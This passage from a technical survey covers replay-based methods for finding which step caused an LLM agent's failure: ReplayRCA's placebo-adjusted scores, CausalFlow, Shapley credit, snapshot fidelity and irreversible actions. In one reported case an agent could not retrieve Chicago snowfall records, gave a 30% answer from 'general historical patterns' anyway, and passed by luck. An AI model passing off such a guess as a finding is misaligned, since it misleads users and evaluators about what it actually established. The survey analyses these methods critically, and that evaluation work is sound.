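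Replay didn't reach 100% because everything from the marked step onwards ran live. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay for exceeding a rate limit. The LLM judge that decided whether two failures were the same also sometimes missed a match, according to a manual audit.

The next test was whether each method could turn the failures into successes:

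| Method | Attempts allowed | Failures repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Replay from the last step, general advice | 1 | 1.31% |
| Replay from a random step, general advice | 1 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun with a critic's advice | 3 | 3.73% |
| Full rerun after self-reflection | 3 | 4.29% |
| Full rerun without advice | 3 | 6.90% |
| Replay from a suspicious step, specific advice | 1 | 20.15% |

The most successful method uses rules to look for symptoms such as a repeated action, an ignored error or a broken constraint. A model can reject symptoms that the rules flag but can't add its own. SymTrace then returns to the first step that scores above a threshold, and the system retries it with a note describing the symptom and the evidence.

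Replays from random steps did badly, so going back to an earlier step isn't enough by itself. The targeted method used both a better-chosen step and more specific advice, and the experiment can't separate their effects. It also has no placebo replay from the suspicious step, so some of the 20.15% may be luck.

The recorded call counts weaken the comparison with full reruns. With up to three attempts per failure, the reruns without advice must have taken more than 1,500 attempts, but the researchers recorded only 1,021 API calls for them. They recorded 1,328 calls for the targeted method's 536 attempts. Either the software missed some of the calls made by the full reruns, or many of those attempts ended before calling a model.

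Repeated runs give better evidence that outcomes were unstable. Luan and colleagues took 54 successful runs and ran each task three more times with the same settings. Of these 162 attempts, 85 failed.

A rerun can also pass when the problem hasn't been fixed. One task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve between 2014 and 2023. The system couldn't extract the weather records from the web pages in the original run or in the repair attempts. In one rerun it answered 30% anyway, based on what it described as general historical patterns, and passed because 30% happened to be right.

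### Scoring diagnoses by whether they work

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to compare models as diagnosticians. A model reads a failed run and names one step and one action to put in its place. The software restores the run to that point, performs the new action and lets the original agent continue. The score, called causal repair, is

ρ(t, a′) = (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, a′) − (1/k) Σ Yⱼ(t, aₜ)

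where t is the chosen step, a′ the new action and aₜ the agent's original action. Yⱼ is 1 if continuation j passes the final check and 0 if it fails. The second term is the placebo. Canale and Soulis used five continuations for each term (k = 5), so a single diagnosis can score from −100 to +100 points in steps of 20.

The runs take place in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents issue refunds, handle product recalls and adjust stock. The simulation always gives the same response to the same sequence of actions. To restore a run, the software repeats the earlier actions and checks that every response is identical to the recorded one. The diagnosing model can't pass instructions to the agent, because the software removes or shortens any free text in the new action.

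Canale and Soulis kept only failures that were stable enough to test. The agent had to fail at least two of three fresh attempts at the task. They then replayed the agent's own action at its first irreversible step, such as a refund or an email, and kept the failure if at most one of five continuations succeeded. This left 62 failures, averaging 66 steps each.

#### Results for 13 models

Grok 4.7 scored highest, at +51.3 points, and Claude Haiku 5.5 scored lowest, at +32.3. None of the 78 pairwise differences between models was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the ranking means little. The Claude models also ran below their highest reasoning setting. At the highest setting, Haiku scored +47.4, which would have put it fourth.

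Subtracting the placebo sometimes changed how the models ranked. The agent succeeded after 47.7% of Claude Fable 5.1's corrections and 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's. But Fable tended to choose steps where the agent was more likely to recover anyway, so its causal repair was +36.1, compared with +42.9 for Opus.

Canale and Soulis also scored the models as a label-based benchmark would. For each failure, the label was the step that the other models chose most often. GPT-6 Astra agreed with this label most often, on 87% of failures, but ranked eighth on causal repair. The two rankings of the 13 models had a correlation of 0.43.

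This may mean that agreeing on a step and repairing it are different skills, but noise could explain much of the gap. When Canale and Soulis split the failures into random halves and ranked the models on each half by causal repair, the two rankings had an average correlation of only 0.47. Diagnoses that named the most popular step also scored higher on average than the others (+48.1 compared with +30.5). Human labels might give a different result. Positional rules were less useful here than on some label-based benchmarks. Forcing GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step lowered its score from +45.2 to +28.1.

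GPT-6.1 Sol was also much weaker at live intervention, where it had to decide during the run whether to replace an action, without knowing that the run would fail. It scored +30.6 in this setting on the same 62 runs.

#### One step apart

In one of the 62 failures, a customer wanted compensation for late deliveries. The agent calculated the amount due on each order and issued the refunds, the last at step 42. It emailed the customer at step 43 and declared the task finished at step 44. The final check found nothing wrong with the refunds, but the email lacked required content.

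The 13 models proposed these corrections:

| Step | Correction | Models | Successes with correction | Successes with placebo | Causal repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | Send a different email | 7 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +80 |
| 43 | Send a different email | 2 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up an order | 2 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +60 |
| 34 | Look up another order | 1 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | +20 |
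| 42 | Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 | −60 |

Most of the models replaced the faulty email. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead chose the step just before it and increased a refund that was already correct. The agent couldn't take the money back, so every continuation failed.

The score was −60 and not zero because the agent sometimes succeeded in the placebo replays. When the replay started at step 42 with the original refund, the agent wrote a new email and got it right three times out of five. Gemini's correction removed that chance. When the replay started at step 43, the placebo sent the original faulty email again, and the agent recovered only once. A placebo from a different step would therefore have given the wrong baseline.

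Five continuations are enough to show that the larger refund was a bad idea, but too few to measure precisely how much harm it did. With three successes out of five, the true placebo success rate at step 42 could be anywhere from about 15% to 95%.

### Errors that matter only together

ReplayRCA tests one change at a time, but a failure may depend on several steps. Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalFlow*, test the steps of a failed run in turn and give each a causal responsibility score:

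CRS(i) = 1 if at least one of K replacements for step i makes the run succeed, and 0 otherwise

Trying three model-written replacements per step (K = 3) produced a successful repair for 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%). The tasks were mathematics, programming and two kinds of web research.

Several steps in the same run can score 1, as the first four steps of the lamp run would. The score doesn't show how to divide the blame among them.

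Because a single success is enough, the score is also sensitive to luck. If a run has a 20% chance of recovering no matter what the developer changes, at least one of three replays will succeed 49% of the time. A placebo would reveal this, but CausalFlow doesn't use one. Luck isn't a problem when the later steps are ordinary code that always gives the same result. On the web research tasks, CausalFlow had a model predict whether each repair would have worked instead of rerunning the later steps. A manual check suggested that these predictions were right about 86% to 91% of the time.

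#### Asking the agent to decide again

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) replays a run from a given step without needing anyone to propose a correction. The tool has the same model decide again at that step, then lets the run continue. After many repetitions, it estimates how much less often the run fails.

Early steps can look important just because replaying them also reruns every later step. If the shop replays the lamp run from the query rewriter, the checker gets another chance to reject the $80 payment, even if the new rewrite is the same as the old one. Shah therefore looks for the latest step where deciding again makes a measurable difference. In the lamp run, that would be the checker, which is also the decisive step under Chen and colleagues' definition.

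#### Dividing credit with the Shapley value

The latest-step rule still assigns responsibility to only one step. To share responsibility between steps, Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a team's result among its members. Members are added one at a time, and each member's share is the average change in the result when that member is added, taken over every possible order.

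Take a simpler refund workflow where the customer gets the wrong amount only if the planner proposes it and the checker approves it. In the failed run, both made their mistake. Suppose that when either of them decides again, it makes the same mistake 30% of the time, whatever the other does. The chance of a wrong refund then depends on which decisions the replay keeps:

| Decisions kept from the failed run | Chance of a wrong refund |
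|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 |
| Planner's only | 0.30 |
| Checker's only | 0.30 |
| Both | 1.00 |

If the planner comes first in the order, keeping its decision raises the chance from 0.09 to 0.30, which is an increase of 0.21. If it comes second, the increase is from 0.30 to 1.00, or 0.70. The planner's Shapley value is the average of the two:

(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

The checker's value is the same, and the two values add up to 0.91, the full difference between keeping neither decision and keeping both. Testing one step at a time would give each decision an effect of 0.70, for a total of 1.40, which counts part of the effect twice.

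Shah tested the tool on an artificial example where two steps caused a failure only in combination and a third step was irrelevant. The correct total was 0.91, as in the refund example. The tool estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for the third. This shows that the calculation works when the causes are known, but Shah did not test its accuracy on failures of real agents.

A developer also can't tell from equal Shapley values how many steps to fix. In the refund example, fixing either step would prevent the failure. If an agent instead pays the wrong amount and also forgets a required email, and either mistake alone fails the run, the two steps would again have equal values, but the developer would have to fix both. A method that changes one step at a time would find no repair. ReplayRCA probably contains some failures like this. For five of its 62 failures, no model found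 a repair, and in the 13 failures with three or more kinds of error, the average causal repair was only +13.4.

### Restoring the environment

A replay is informative only if the restored run is in the same state as the original, and some differences are hard to notice. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, took snapshots at 24 points in a simulation where tools sometimes failed at random. They restored each snapshot five times, using the same random seed as the original process, and continued with a fixed program instead of a model. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 of the 24 points when tools failed 5% of the time, and at 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

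The snapshots had not recorded the original process's position in its random number sequence. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored that position as well, every copy matched. The final grade was the same throughout, so checking only outcomes would have missed the problem. Comparing restored copies with one another would also have missed it, so it is more useful to compare an unchanged replay with the original run.

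Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, found a similar problem in 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. They reran the recorded code and required the printed output, database changes and test results to match. With the declared settings, 42 runs matched. When they reset the random number generator before every interaction, 68 did. Many of the mismatches were minor differences in printed text. Without the check on printed output, 66 runs matched with the declared settings and 70 with the resets.

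A run that passes all these checks can still differ in ways that matter later. In one AppWorld run, the agent had logged in many times. One version of the replay produced 20 different login tokens, while the other produced the same token each time. The printed output and the database were identical. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to use the first one. It still worked in the version with 20 different tokens, but was rejected in the other, where it was the same token they had just logged out with.

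Coding agents have a related problem, because some frameworks undo changes to files but leave background programs running. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that those programs may still hold information about the old files. In the paper's comparison of existing tools, disk snapshots leave out running programs, and snapshots from Firecracker, which runs virtual machines, leave out files. A faithful replay needs both files and running programs, saved at the same moment. The outside world is often harder to capture, since a snapshot of the shop's server doesn't include the bank or the customer's inbox.

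### Actions that nobody can undo

If the shop replayed the lamp run against its real payment system, the customer could receive up to ten more refunds from the five corrected replays and five placebos. Replays therefore need a copy of the system with simulated payments and emails. Shah's tool is not designed for real tools with side effects. *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (Liu and Li, 2026), a survey of agent costs and benefits, lists irreversible operations among the main limits on this kind of test.

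Feeding back recorded results prevents repeated payments but can cause a different error. Suppose an agent creates a return label at step 3 and looks it up at step 8. If the shop replays the run from step 5, the software returns the recorded message that the label exists but doesn't create one. The live lookup at step 8 then fails, and the developer may blame the change at step 5. Luan and colleagues acknowledge this limit of SymTrace, but they kept all 536 failures in their results, including any it might have affected.

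### The cost of testing each step

Testing every step of a long run takes many model calls. With five corrected replays and five placebos at each step, a 66-step run would need 660 continuations. Each continuation would cover about half the run on average, so at one model call per step the test would take roughly 22,000 calls. Exact Shapley values are impractical to compute for a run of this length because the number of combinations doubles with every step, so Shah estimates them from a random sample of orders.

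Reading the trace first greatly reduces the number of continuations needed. If a model narrows the run down to four suspicious steps, the shop needs only 40. *VERSE* (2026), which repairs coding agents' runs, uses a simpler safeguard against lucky recoveries and counts a repair only if it also succeeds in a second replay. If a run has a 20% chance of recovering by luck, it will do so twice in a row only 4% of the time.

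Some replays need no model calls. Naagarajan and Streif verified their decisive steps on τ-bench by repeating only the recorded database changes. This is fast, but it finds the step after which the run could no longer succeed rather than a change that would have fixed it.

Intermittent failures need the most replays, and they may make up a larger share of failures as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect stable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent than the ones behind their 62 failures. In 210 first attempts, they found three failures that happened repeatedly. When they replayed those three, the agent succeeded in 60%, 80% and 80% of the continuations, so none was stable enough to use.

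### When a repair works but the cause remains

A replay tests a particular correction, so a bad correction can hide the fact that a step caused the failure. In the late-delivery example, three models' corrections replaced step 34 with an order lookup. Two looked up one order and scored +60, while the third looked up another and scored +20. Similarly, Yoon and Kim's repair to the router, the component with the most blame, made results worse. A developer should try more than one correction before ruling out a step.

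A correction that reveals the answer can also make the wrong step look responsible. If a developer inserts "the right refund is $40" at any step before the payment, the run will probably succeed, whether or not that step was at fault. *AgenTracer* (2025) used "oracle guidance" to replace agents' actions when it labelled decisive steps, so its labels could have this problem. CausalFlow gave the correct answer to the model that wrote its repairs, but instructed it not to use the answer directly. On one of the web research benchmarks, the full method repaired 21.9% of failures, and removing the answer lowered that rate by 21 percentage points.

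Even a fair correction may not reveal where the problem began. In an example from Canale and Soulis, an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays the wrong amount at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the payment can rescue the run, and both corrections would get a good score. Canale and Soulis say a study of why agents fail would need labels as well as replays.

A developer's choice depends on the purpose of the repair. Correcting the amount at step 40 helps one customer, but the agent may skip the policy again on later requests. The shop could turn each successful correction into a permanent change, such as a new instruction or an assertion that blocks payment until the agent has read the policy. It could then run both versions on other requests and keep the one that prevents more wrong refunds.
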